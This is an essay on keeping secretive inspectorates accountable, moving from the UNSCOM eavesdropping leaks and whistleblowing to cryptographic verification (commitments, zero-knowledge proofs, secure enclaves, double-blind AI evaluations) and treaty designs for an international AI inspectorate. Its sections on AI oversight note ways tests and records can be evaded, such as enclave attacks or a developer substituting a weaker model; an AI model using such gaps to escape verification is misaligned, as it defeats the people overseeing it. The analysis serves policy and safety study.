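In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq. In March the Washington Post reported that, in a separate operation lasting about three years, American agencies had hidden listening equipment in the system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras back to Baghdad. They used it to intercept Iraqi military messages unrelated to banned weapons, without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying for Washington, and part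 of that accusation turned out to be true.

The inspectors had already left Iraq when newspapers published the leaks. They withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and Iraq would not let them return. After the newspaper reports, few governments were willing to press Iraq to take the same organisation back. The Security Council replaced it a year later with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which did not begin inspections until November 2002. Iraq therefore went almost four years without international inspectors looking for chemical or biological weapons.

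UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees, paid from the sale of Iraqi oil instead of by their own governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving nothing in return. These rules made the inspectors less useful to spies, but also less attractive to governments that expected something for their help. UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections before the 2003 invasion and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and American investigators found none afterwards.

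It is hard to say whether the disclosures did more good than harm. They revealed an abuse that UNSCOM's own leaders had not known about, but they came too late to stop the eavesdropping because the inspectors had already left Iraq. The long gap in inspections also left governments to guess what weapons Iraq had, and some guessed wrong.

### Sagar on leaks

The political theorist Rahul Sagar argued in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that democracies need leaks but can't rely on them. He accepted that states have to keep some secrets, and asked how to stop officials from using secrecy to hide wrongdoing. Judges usually lack the knowledge to contradict officials about national security. Legislators can see more, but they have to do much of their work in secret too, so voters can't tell how well they do it. The remaining check is insiders who disclose secrets without permission.

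Sagar thought that an unauthorized disclosure was justified only if it revealed wrongdoing, rested on clear evidence, posed no disproportionate threat to public safety and revealed no more than necessary. He thought the person responsible should also give their name, so that the public could judge their motives. But people who give their names often lose their jobs or go to prison, so most prefer to stay anonymous. The public then can't see who chose the documents or what that person left out, and a leaker can mislead people as easily as an official can.

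The two cases fit his argument well. The reports about UNSCOM revealed a clear abuse but relied heavily on anonymous officials. Henderson and Whelan eventually spoke under their own names, but the documents mostly showed a scientific disagreement, and nobody has established who leaked Henderson's assessment.

Even a genuine document can mislead. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. The report mentioned traces of BZ, a chemical that Western armies had once used, and Lavrov suggested that BZ had poisoned Skripal. A few days later the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had sent to check the laboratory's work.

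One reply to Sagar is that a leak doesn't have to be reliable if it only starts an investigation. Edward Snowden's disclosures led an expert board to examine the secret evidence and determine whether collecting phone records was useful, which the disclosures themselves had not settled. On this view, leaks are worth having even if some turn out to be false alarms. The reply works only if someone trustworthy then investigates. After the Douma leaks, the OPCW investigated the leakers and left the substance of their claims to another team inside the organisation.

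Pozen argues in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that American officials leak constantly and that the government rarely prosecutes them, partly because many leaks help it to explain or promote its policies. Leaks therefore seem less of a check on power than Sagar hoped, since powerful officials can use them too. An inspectorate probably could not copy the American system, because it would have a much smaller staff, fewer journalists following it, and member states with good reasons to leak selectively.

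Better internal channels might make most leaks unnecessary. Sagar's reasoning gives some reason to doubt this, because the officials who run a channel may be the ones who did wrong. But the Douma inspectors did complain internally first, and the leaks might not have happened if someone had listened.

### Disagreeing without leaking

The simplest remedy is to record dissent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees submit a *differing professional opinion* if they think a technical decision is wrong. A small panel reviews the opinion, including someone from a list the employee proposes, and the employee can appeal. If the employee agrees, the commission can publish the result. A similar procedure at the OPCW would have given Henderson an official answer, and the mission would not have had to explain later why it had ignored him.

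Recording an objection does little good if the people who need to know about it never read it. American analysts' doubts that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, for example, stayed in a classified report until after the invasion. Dissent can also be mistaken, and a government may quote a lone dissenting inspector without mentioning the majority's view. An inspectorate can reduce this danger by publishing its answer beside the objection, as courts publish a majority judgment with a dissent.

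Some disputes need an independent technical review. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* argued that the mission had not considered competing explanations and had merged all the witnesses' testimony into a single account. Outside experts with access to the secret file could have checked both points and compared Henderson's calculations with those of the mission's three experts, without publishing anyone's name. The second team did much of this work thoroughly, but it belonged to the OPCW's secretariat, so a reader who distrusted the OPCW in 2019 had no obvious reason to trust it in 2023.

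Neither remedy would have helped much at UNSCOM, where the problem was a hidden operation rather than a disputed conclusion. An inspector who noticed a strange device in the camera network could not safely report it to the government that had lent her to the UN if that government had installed it. She would have needed a cleared overseer who did not answer to any one member state and could order a search of the equipment.

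An overseer like that has to be able to protect the people who come to her. Even organisations with rules on whistleblowing often fail at this. Francesco Zambon, a World Health Organization (WHO) official, said he suffered retaliation after the WHO withdrew a report less than 24 hours after publishing it. An internal appeals board thought he was probably entitled to protection as a whistleblower, but neither the WHO nor the International Labour Organization's tribunal recognised him as one, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*. Staff who hear about such cases may well decide that an anonymous leak is safer.

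An AI inspectorate could easily provide part of this protection. It could promise in its rules that a tester who sends a concern through the approved channel has not breached confidentiality, even if she has left or turns out to be wrong. It could also require a written answer within, say, 30 days. Whelan waited about three months for a reply to his first letter, and the reply did not discuss the toxicology.

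Choosing who receives these reports is harder. In 2019 Whelan's supporters wanted the inspectors to address the Conference of the States Parties, which includes all the OPCW's members. Among them were Syria, which was under investigation, and Russia, its main ally. Discussing secret evidence there could have put witnesses at risk. A small panel could hear the same evidence more safely, but governments would have to agree on who sits on it before the first dispute, when none of them knew whose conduct it would judge.

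## Can outsiders check what they are not allowed to see?

A panel that hears secret evidence can settle a dispute among inspectors, but everyone else still has to trust the panel. Computer scientists have developed tools that reduce how much trust this takes. An inspectorate could use them to prove some facts about a secret file to people who never see it, but not to prove that the file's contents are accurate.

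### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *structured transparency* for this aim. People first decide who should learn what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge, then use technology and institutions to enforce that decision. The idea is much older. In a secret ballot, everyone learns the result but nobody learns how a neighbour voted. A sniffer dog can show that a suitcase contains no explosives without anyone seeing what else is in it.

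Three problems make outside checks difficult. The first is the *copy problem*. Once a developer has given inspectors a copy of its records, it can't control what they do with that copy. The second is the *bundling problem*. A record that proves one fact usually reveals others. A barman only needs to know that a customer is old enough to drink, but her driving licence also shows her name and address. If she cut out her date of birth and showed him only that, it would prove nothing.

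People often deal with both problems by appointing someone who sees everything and passes on only what matters. This creates the *recursive oversight problem*, because someone else then has to oversee that person. Cleared overseers are an example of this approach and have the same weakness.

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five components and compare them to sending a letter. The last column applies them to a check for forbidden training runs in a data centre:

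| Component | In a letter | In an AI inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy: those who process the information can't read it | The envelope | Software checks the company's records, but no inspector reads them |
| Output privacy: the recipient can't work out more than the result was meant to reveal | What the writer leaves out | The answer "no forbidden run" doesn't show what the company did train |
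| Input verification: the recipient can check where the information came from | The signature | The records come from the company's real chips |
| Output verification: the recipient can check how someone processed it | The unbroken wax seal | The software that both sides approved produced the answer |
| Flow governance: nobody can change the arrangement alone | A safe that only the recipient can open | A new question needs the consent of both sides |

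Privacy and verification used to conflict because an auditor had to read a company's accounts to check them. Trask and colleagues argue that newer tools greatly reduce this conflict, though they accept that nobody can fully solve the copy problem, which is that anyone who receives information can copy and reuse it.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), adds an *edit problem*. Whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on. For example, a hospital might know that testers approved a model, but not whether the developer has changed it since.

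### Four tools

A *cryptographic commitment* works like a sealed envelope left in public view. The inspectorate adds a long random number to a finding and puts both through a public formula, called a hash function, that turns any text into a short code. It publishes the code and keeps the finding secret. Years later it can show a judge the finding and the random number, and the judge can run the formula again. The new code won't match the published one if anyone has changed even a comma.

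Without the random number, an outsider who knew that the finding said either "safe" or "dangerous" could put both words through the formula and see which one gave the published code. A commitment proves that a document existed when the code appeared and that nobody has altered it since. People still have to trust the formula. They also need to know that nobody can replace the published codes, so it helps if many organisations keep copies.

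A *zero-knowledge proof* is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, which look the same to her colour-blind friend Ben. He doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. When she is right every time, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

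Computers can produce a short written version of such a proof, which anyone can check later. An inspectorate could use one to show that a model's secret score was above a secret threshold. However, someone has to set up some efficient versions with secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could "prove" false statements. If several organisations do the setup together, the proofs are safe as long as at least one organisation is honest and destroys its part.

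In *secure multi-party computation*, several people calculate a result from figures they keep secret from each other. Suppose that three developers have had 4, 9 and 2 safety incidents and want to publish only the total. Each splits its figure into three random-looking numbers and sends one to each of three helpers:

| | Helper 1 | Helper 2 | Helper 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 51 | −30 | −17 | 4 |
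| Developer B | −12 | 40 | −19 | 9 |
| Developer C | 8 | −25 | 19 | 2 |
| Total | 47 | −15 | −17 | 15 |

Each helper announces only the total of its own column, and the three totals add up to 15. No helper learns any developer's figure. The developers have to trust that the helpers won't all pool the numbers they hold, and everyone has to trust that the developers entered their true figures. If only two developers took part, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's, which is a failure of output privacy.

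A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The manufacturer also builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. Two organisations can therefore check that the enclave is running the program they agreed on before either sends it data. They still have to trust the manufacturer, the program and the chip's resistance to attack. Enclaves are much faster than most purely mathematical methods, which is why the recent AI experiments have used them.

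### Proving that a secret process followed its rules

Joshua Kroll and six colleagues applied some of these tools to government decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argued that publishing a computer program is often neither necessary nor enough to show that an agency used it fairly. People mostly want to know whether the agency chose its rule in advance and applied it to everyone alike. The agency can prove this by first publishing a commitment to the rule, then providing a zero-knowledge proof with each decision to show that the decision followed from that rule.

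The White House could have used this method for its secret threshold for "covered" AI models. The developer of a covered model could have checked that officials had applied the same threshold to its competitors, without learning the score that would have let it cheat. The method could not show that the threshold was sensible. It also would not work for decisions that depend on an official's judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula.

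The most detailed design concerns court orders for electronic surveillance. American police who want a suspect's emails get an order from a judge and take it to a company such as Google. Courts often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the suspect. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget to unseal many of them, so orders that were meant to be sealed temporarily stay secret permanently. He proposed a public cover sheet listing a few basic facts about each order.

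Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, replaced the sheet of paper with cryptography:

1. The judge publishes a commitment to the order and the date on which its secrecy ends. These go on a public list that people can add to but can't edit.
2. The police publish a commitment to their request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches a judge's order.
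3. The company publishes a commitment to the data it handed over and a proof that the order covered it.
4. The courts use multi-party computation to publish totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google, without revealing any judge's figures to the others.

The scheme would make some abuses much harder. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under the scheme, a forger could not have produced a valid proof, because there would have been no judge's commitment for it to match.

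The proofs take little computing. Each is 287 bytes long. Making one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking the simpler kinds took a few milliseconds. If the police didn't want to reveal which order they were using, they could prove that it was one of 1,000 recent orders. Checking that proof took about a third of a second.

Totals were harder to compute at first. When 300 simulated judges all calculated together, adding up one figure took nearly eight minutes. Frankle and colleagues then had each judge send shares to 12 appeal courts, which did the rest of the calculation. With this change, a total for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. More complicated questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders, could still take tens of minutes, which would be acceptable for a report published once or twice a year.

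These tests used random data and simulated all the judges on a single computer. They show that the computation is practical, but not that judges would use the system. The researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges in 2018, according to MIT News. In a quiet district with only one judge, a commitment could also warn a gang that someone is watching it, so judges might have to publish under the name of a whole region.

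*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) goes further and proposes proofs for cases where the rules are secret too. An agency could show the public that its records comply with a law the public cannot read. The system would also prevent officials from back-dating records and make them account for anything they deleted.

If the NSA had needed a proof that each number it looked up in its collection of phone records was on an approved list, the court could have noticed the improper lookups much sooner, provided that the agency had logged every search. But the NSA could also have given a valid proof that it was obeying the court's secret interpretation of the law, and citizens still wouldn't have known that this interpretation covered their own calls. Proofs of compliance with secret rules are therefore useful to overseers who have read the rules, but much less useful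 to everyone else.

### Checking 30 findings out of 200

An inspectorate could start with a much simpler method. Suppose it makes 200 secret findings in a year and publishes a commitment to each one. Afterwards, a public source of random numbers that the inspectorate can't predict or influence, such as a lottery draw, selects 30. Cleared reviewers read those 30 in full, with the evidence, and announce how many were false. The inspectorate can't swap a bad finding for a better one after the draw, because the new finding wouldn't match the published commitment.

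If 20 of the 200 findings are false, the reviewers miss all of them only if all 30 selected findings come from the 180 true ones. The chance that the first selected finding is true is 180 in 200. If it is, the chance for the second is 179 in 199, and so on for 30 findings:

180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × … × 151/171 ≈ 0.032

The reviewers therefore have about a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one false finding. If only two are false, the calculation is shorter. The chance that the first false finding is among the 170 that nobody reads is 170 in 200, and the chance that the second is there too is then 169 in 199:

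170/200 × 169/199 ≈ 0.722

The chance of catching at least one is now only about 28 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the reviewers would have to read 155 of the 200 findings. A random sample is therefore likely to reveal that an inspectorate is careless or routinely dishonest, but it will probably miss one or two findings that a minister asked the inspectorate to change. If the inspectorate falsified two findings every year, though, five yearly samples would have about an 80 per cent chance of catching at least one.

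The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every false finding they read. If they recognise only half, the chances fall from 97 to about 80 per cent, and from 28 to about 14 per cent. Reviewers might also disagree about whether a finding is false, as the inspectors did about Douma.

An inspectorate could improve reviewers' chances of catching a false finding by dividing its findings into groups. Reviewers would read every finding that cleared a very powerful model, since a minister would be most tempted to falsify those, and only a sample of the rest. The groups would have to be public and fixed in advance, or officials could move an awkward finding into the group that reviewers only sample.

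### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

Physicists have used metal and neutrons to build a version of a zero-knowledge proof. Under a future disarmament treaty, inspectors might need to confirm that an object due to be destroyed is a real nuclear warhead, not a dummy. Any measurement good enough to show this would normally also reveal how to build one. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid this problem in *Nature* in 2014.

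The method compares the object with a reference warhead that inspectors have chosen at random, for instance from a deployed missile. Neutrons pass through each object into a set of detectors, where they leave tiny bubbles. Suppose a real warhead would produce 600 bubbles in one detector. That number is secret because it reveals something about the design. The two sides agree that every detector should end up with 1,000 bubbles, so the owner secretly puts 400 in that detector beforehand. After the measurement, inspectors count 1,000 bubbles, give or take random variation, and learn only that the object behaved as expected.

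The owner could try to cheat by preparing the detectors to suit a dummy. If the dummy produced 700 bubbles, he would put in 300 beforehand. To prevent this, he has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the other object. If he has prepared one set for a dummy, there is an even chance that the inspectors will use it on the reference warhead, and the counts will then be visibly wrong. After five rounds with new detectors, his chance of escaping detection is only 1 in 32. As with Anna and Ben, the proof depends on one side making choices the other can't predict.

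In 2016 a team at Princeton showed that the method could tell arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes apart without revealing how the cubes were arranged. Two years later, researchers at MIT tested a different method on mock warheads containing depleted uranium. Neither group used a real warhead, and no treaty relies on either method yet.

The comparison with AI is helpful but limited. These experiments check whether two objects are the same. This is easy with AI models, because anyone with access to two copies can compare their hashes, which also solves the edit problem. But inspectors mostly want to know whether a model is dangerous, and there is no reference model to compare it with, so they have to test it.

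### Tests that neither side can read

In an ordinary test of an AI model, either the developer sees the testers' questions or the testers get access to the model. An enclave could keep both private.

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, first tried this in 2024 with staff from AISI, the British testing institute, and from Anthropic. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes. The computers ran for little more than a minute, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

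The first test with real secrets followed in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced in August that outside testers had examined one of Google's Gemini models without either side seeing the other's secrets. One group of testers came from AVERI, an American institute for AI auditing, and the other from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The testing went roughly like this:

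1. One side starts an enclave, and both check the signed hash of its software.
2. Google sends its model to the enclave through an encrypted connection, and the testers send their questions.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. It may hide parts of its own code if the software can show that those parts only use functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends out the agreed results.
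5. The enclave shuts down and erases what it held.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an evaluation in which Google could not see the testers' questions or the model's answers, and the testers could not see the model's weights.

The technical paper, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious about what this guarantees. It acknowledges that Google could not easily rewrite all its code to use only functions from the approved list, so some of the code escaped inspection, which AVERI accepted. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matched the published version. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what software was running.

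These gaps matter because Google owned and ran the computers, and AVERI wanted to hide its questions from Google. An enclave protects data well as long as the company that runs the computers and the company that made the chips don't work together against the user. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, but AVERI still had to rely to some extent on Google's good faith, which the test was meant to make unnecessary.

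Enclaves can also fail under physical attack. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, working with a security company, described an attack called TEE.fail. They connected a device that cost less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. Trask and colleagues are therefore too confident when they write that a cloud company could not recover the data even if it physically inspected the memory. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which the owner of a data centre has. An inspectorate that wanted to hide its questions from a developer should at least avoid running the test on the developer's own machines.

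The pilot was also small, testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models, on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many chips, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about how a model works. The 2026 paper gives no scores, so the public learned that a private test was possible but not how the model did.

NIST, the parent institute of the American testing centre, is collaborating with OpenMined to use the same software for evaluations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building such guarantees into AI chips. A developer could then also prove that it had run certain tests at regular intervals while training a model. Such proof would be useful because a single test before release shows nothing about what the developer knew earlier, but it would require new chips.

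### A data centre that rivals check together

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers existing enclaves probably good enough for commercial models, but not safe to rely on between rival states. For those he describes a stronger system, which he and his colleagues at Oxford had proposed a year earlier. It has three steps:

1. A state runs its AI work in its own data centres. Added hardware, which both sides trust, records commitments to that work without revealing any of it.
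2. Later the state brings the underlying data for some of that work to a separate, very secure data centre that both sides oversee. Computers there compare the data with the earlier commitments, so the state can't substitute something harmless.
3. Software that both sides have inspected tests whether the work followed the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

Harack thinks programs have an advantage over human inspectors, who remember whatever they happen to notice. Both sides can read a program line by line and confirm that it keeps only the answer. The tests can also stay secret from the inspected state. These two promises conflict somewhat, because a state that can't read the whole test needs another way to be sure that the test doesn't extract too much. The approved list of functions in the Gemini pilot is one attempt to provide this.

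The system could reduce the trade-off between transparency and security that has prevented other agreements, but a rival that bugged the shared data centre could learn more there than from years of ordinary spying. The commitments cover only chips with the added hardware, so inspectors would still have to look for secret data centres in other ways.

No pair of states has built anything like this. The five-year estimate by Harack and colleagues uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but it also assumes serious work on both the added hardware and the shared data centre. States could begin much sooner with ordinary commitments. If a state published codes computed from its records today, inspectors could check years later that nobody had rewritten the records, even if there is not yet a safe way to examine them.

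### What a valid proof can still hide

Cryptography can show that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true to begin with. A cryptographic commitment to the forged letters about uranium from Niger would have shown that the letters hadn't changed since it was published, even though they were fake. Cameras and chips that sign their own data make this kind of fraud harder, but they don't help if someone points the camera at the wrong door or gives testers a weaker model than the one on sale.

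A finding that nobody records is even harder to catch. The sample of 30 can't include a 201st finding for which the inspectorate never published a code. Frankle and colleagues concede that no technology can force people to log what they do, and rely partly on having two parties keep records of the same event. An AI inspectorate could likewise require the developer and the testers each to publish a commitment whenever a test began, so that a missing entry on one side would show up. But if both wanted to hide a result, they could both leave it out, and it would then come out only if an employee revealed it.

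Someone also has to choose the questions. An enclave can correctly run a test that misses the most dangerous thing a model can do, and then certify that the model passed. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a system can enforce an "ideal" flow of information and still leave open the question "ideal for whom?" The developers and officials who design the test may not ask what a hospital or a neighbouring country would want to know. Asking too many questions could also reveal protected information, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from a million. The two sides would have to limit the total number of questions as well as approve each one.

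Few citizens could check any of these proofs themselves. In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's use of voting computers had been unconstitutional because voters must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge. By that standard, a zero-knowledge proof would not be enough to make an inspectorate publicly accountable.

That standard may be too strict for an inspectorate, whose work most people could not check even if all of it were public. Cryptographic proofs also have an advantage over cleared overseers, because anyone with the skill can examine them without a security clearance. If the software is open and outsiders can rebuild it exactly, a single honest expert can expose a substituted version. Citizens then have to trust that enough independent experts are looking, rather than trust one official panel, and someone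 may have to pay for that work.

Experts can also make the results look simpler than they are. Trask and colleagues hope that people will one day recognise a verified AI test as easily as the padlock that web browsers have used to mark a secure connection. But people could misread a verified test, as many misread the padlock. The padlock shows that nobody else can read the messages between a customer and a website, but many people thought it meant the website was honest, and fraudsters soon got padlocks too.

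## What arrangement could keep a secretive AI inspectorate answerable?

Even with valid proofs and sealed records, someone has to decide who can read an inspectorate's file and who can speak about it. A hypothetical case illustrates how important that decision is.

Suppose that about thirty states, including the United States and China, have agreed not to build AI models that can do AI research without human help. An international inspectorate tests a model at Redfield, a fictional American data centre, by giving it 50 research tasks. The agreement forbids models that complete more than 60 per cent of the tasks. This one completes 32, or 64 per cent, so the inspectors conclude that it has crossed the threshold.

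The inspectors could be wrong if solutions to ten of the tasks had got into the model's training data and the model did those ten from memory. Its real result would then be 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent, which the agreement allows. Because the inspectors hide their tasks from the company and the company guards its training data, neither can easily spot the overlap alone.

An inspectorate could show its evidence only to governments, let an independent panel read it and publish a verdict, or open nearly everything to anyone. A draft treaty already describes the government-only arrangement, and a recent plan describes the open one. The panel arrangement has to be pieced together from smaller proposals and from what outside reviewers already do.

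### Governments as the only audience

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk. A technical body would enforce the ban under an executive council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The two countries would appoint the body's Director-General and act only by consensus, and either could veto the body's decisions.

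The technical body must give Washington and Beijing everything it receives, unfiltered. Other members get much less. The council may invite selected states to its discussions and show them sensitive information, and officials from other states may get a summary of test results. Under an article on model tests, the Director-General may inform the public if he thinks it may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The article leaves open whether Washington or Beijing could veto that, and it mentions only models that states have declared.

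If monitoring reveals worrying abilities, the technical body can order a company to pause training. The United States could veto such an order for Redfield. China could then raise a formal concern, which the United States would have to acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer didn't satisfy China, the dispute would go to the council, where the United States would help judge its own case. The articles on inspections and disputes set no date for telling the public and provide no appeal to an outside body.

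The draft lets a state sabotage or bomb a data centre as a last resort to stop the development of superintelligence. The state must publish a statement explaining its purpose and identifying the target, either at the start or as soon as security permits. The public might therefore first hear about Redfield because someone had attacked it.

More governments would learn of compliance matters under a related draft treaty. Under Article III, a conference of all members elects the council and considers the compliance matters the council reports to it. Thirty governments could then discuss Redfield, but only if the council reported it to them.

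Critics can fairly object that this arrangement provides little accountability, because the accused government helps judge its own case and its citizens are told nothing. Defenders can answer that the two governments could wreck the agreement anyway, so letting others outvote them would only make them leave. Each government would also examine the evidence closely. China, for example, has strong reason to expose an American violation, and its intelligence services can check the inspectors' work.

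This answer is convincing as long as the two governments are rivals who still want the agreement. It fails if both prefer silence, perhaps because each has its own equivalent of Redfield. A two-member forum also stops working when one member stays away. Wasil and colleagues describe a US accusation that Russia had failed to meet in the commission for New START, a later nuclear treaty, since October 2021. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

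### A panel that can publish its verdict

Suppose the treaty also creates a panel of nine judges and scientists, most of them from countries without a leading AI company. The panel automatically receives every finding with its evidence, including findings that the inspectorate's managers have overruled. Within 30 days, it must publish a verdict, its degree of confidence and any dissent. A government can ask the panel to leave out a dangerous detail but can't block the verdict.

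Part of this idea appears in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. It recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. In one version of the deal, called filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded boundary with American and Chinese auditors, who report on what happens there. The public could read redacted reports, but both governments have to approve a report before it leaves the boundary, so Washington could hold back the one on Redfield. An independent panel would improve on this only if it could publish without the governments' approval.

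Outside reviewers already do something similar for companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the reasoning that those models write out before they answer. METR sent the companies private reports, then published a report that included a statement on redactions.

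Reviewers who depend on access to a company's non-public material can still publish conclusions the company doesn't welcome. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material, concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim.

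The work has been harder than the published reports suggest. A METR employee wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* that the reviewers had to justify their questions in advance, so they had little chance of discovering a danger nobody had thought of. Companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. A friend of the employee compared the work to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" A treaty panel would therefore need the right to ask follow-up questions and enough cleared staff to debate the evidence among themselves.

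Many people will object that the major powers would never admit outside reviewers. The United States rejected a proposed way to verify the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing proprietary information. But confidential checks may be especially feasible for large-scale AI, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors' visits can often replace immature technology if governments have the political will, but sceptics doubt that they do.

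But governments have admitted people they trusted much less than a neutral scientist. Under START I, American and Russian inspectors stayed around the clock at some of each other's facilities and checked every vehicle large enough to carry an item limited by the treaty. The panel would ask for less access, because it could read the Redfield file in a guarded room without visiting the site. If Chinese officials had already read that file, Washington could hardly claim that a Swiss judge was the greater danger. Each extra reader still adds some risk of a leak, including to people both governments fear.

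None of those inspectors could publish a conclusion over a government's objection. States would probably resist giving the panel that power more than they would resist giving it access. If they refused, the panel could at least announce each year how many of its conclusions governments had blocked, so that citizens would know to ask about them.

### Openness unless someone shows a harm

The AI Futures Project prefers to open almost everything. Its planners compare four regimes and guess what share of new algorithms, meaning better methods for building AI, would leak under each:

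| Regime | What people outside would see | Share of new algorithms that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and records | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, perhaps redacted | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Very little, because researchers and auditors may not leave the site or send information out | About 14% |
| Shutdown | No large-scale AI research to see | No new algorithms to leak |

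The planners recommend total research transparency. Under this arrangement, people inside the data centre can see everything, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning, except model weights and some training data, which stay closed even to the company's own researchers. Outsiders can buy a share of the data centre's outgoing connection and request any of the open material, and whatever they receive also goes into a free public database. They can also pay to run experiments on the latest models.

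The connection is limited to about one megabyte per second to make weights harder to steal. At that speed, a thief would need almost 12 days to copy a one-terabyte model, even using the whole connection. The limit helps, but it can't protect the weights on its own.

The plan lists in advance which categories of records would stay closed. A stricter rule would open every record unless an official showed that releasing it would do a specific harm. The plan would have no global regulator. In their summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox explain that companies would answer to their own governments and that every country could check on the others. At Redfield, the inspectors would be American and Chinese auditors and any outsider who wanted to look.

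Those outsiders could be very useful, because today the only experts who know the latest research usually work for the companies that governments want to regulate. With open records, a university or a rival company could set tasks of its own for the Redfield model and might find that it scored only 55 per cent. The METR employee also thinks open records would make violations much easier to detect, because reviewers would not have to guess in advance which facts mattered.

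The serious objection to openness is that it would speed up dangerous development. Redfield's code might show others how to build the forbidden model. One reader of *AI 2040: Plan A* argued that people could use newly published techniques to improve models whose weights are already freely available. Another pointed out that nobody can take a technique back after publishing it. A harm test may come too late, because the plan would release much of the research before anyone knew it was dangerous.

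The planners answer that companies would have less reason to race for discoveries that their competitors could see immediately. They also want governments to limit new algorithms directly, so that there is less to leak. They estimate that filtering would still let nearly half of the new algorithms out. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the planners think a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones, because about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare.

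These are guesses, and the planners admit they are not security experts. *Additional research for plan a* says that their team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains very uncertain. That uncertainty is a reason to be careful with an irreversible policy. If research records were held back for a month or two, the panel could check them for dangerous methods before publication, but the delay would also slow outsiders who might find mistakes.

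Governments may never agree to so much openness. The METR employee calls it "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The planners put the chance of something like their plan happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

### When would people learn about Redfield?

The table shows how each arrangement would handle the finding. The entries for governments come from Scher and colleagues' draft. The dates for the panel and for openness are suggestions, since the plan has no timetable for a finding of this kind.

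| | Governments only | Panel that can publish | Openness unless harm is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a day | The American and Chinese governments know | The panel knows too | Anyone can read the finding, the site's name and most records |
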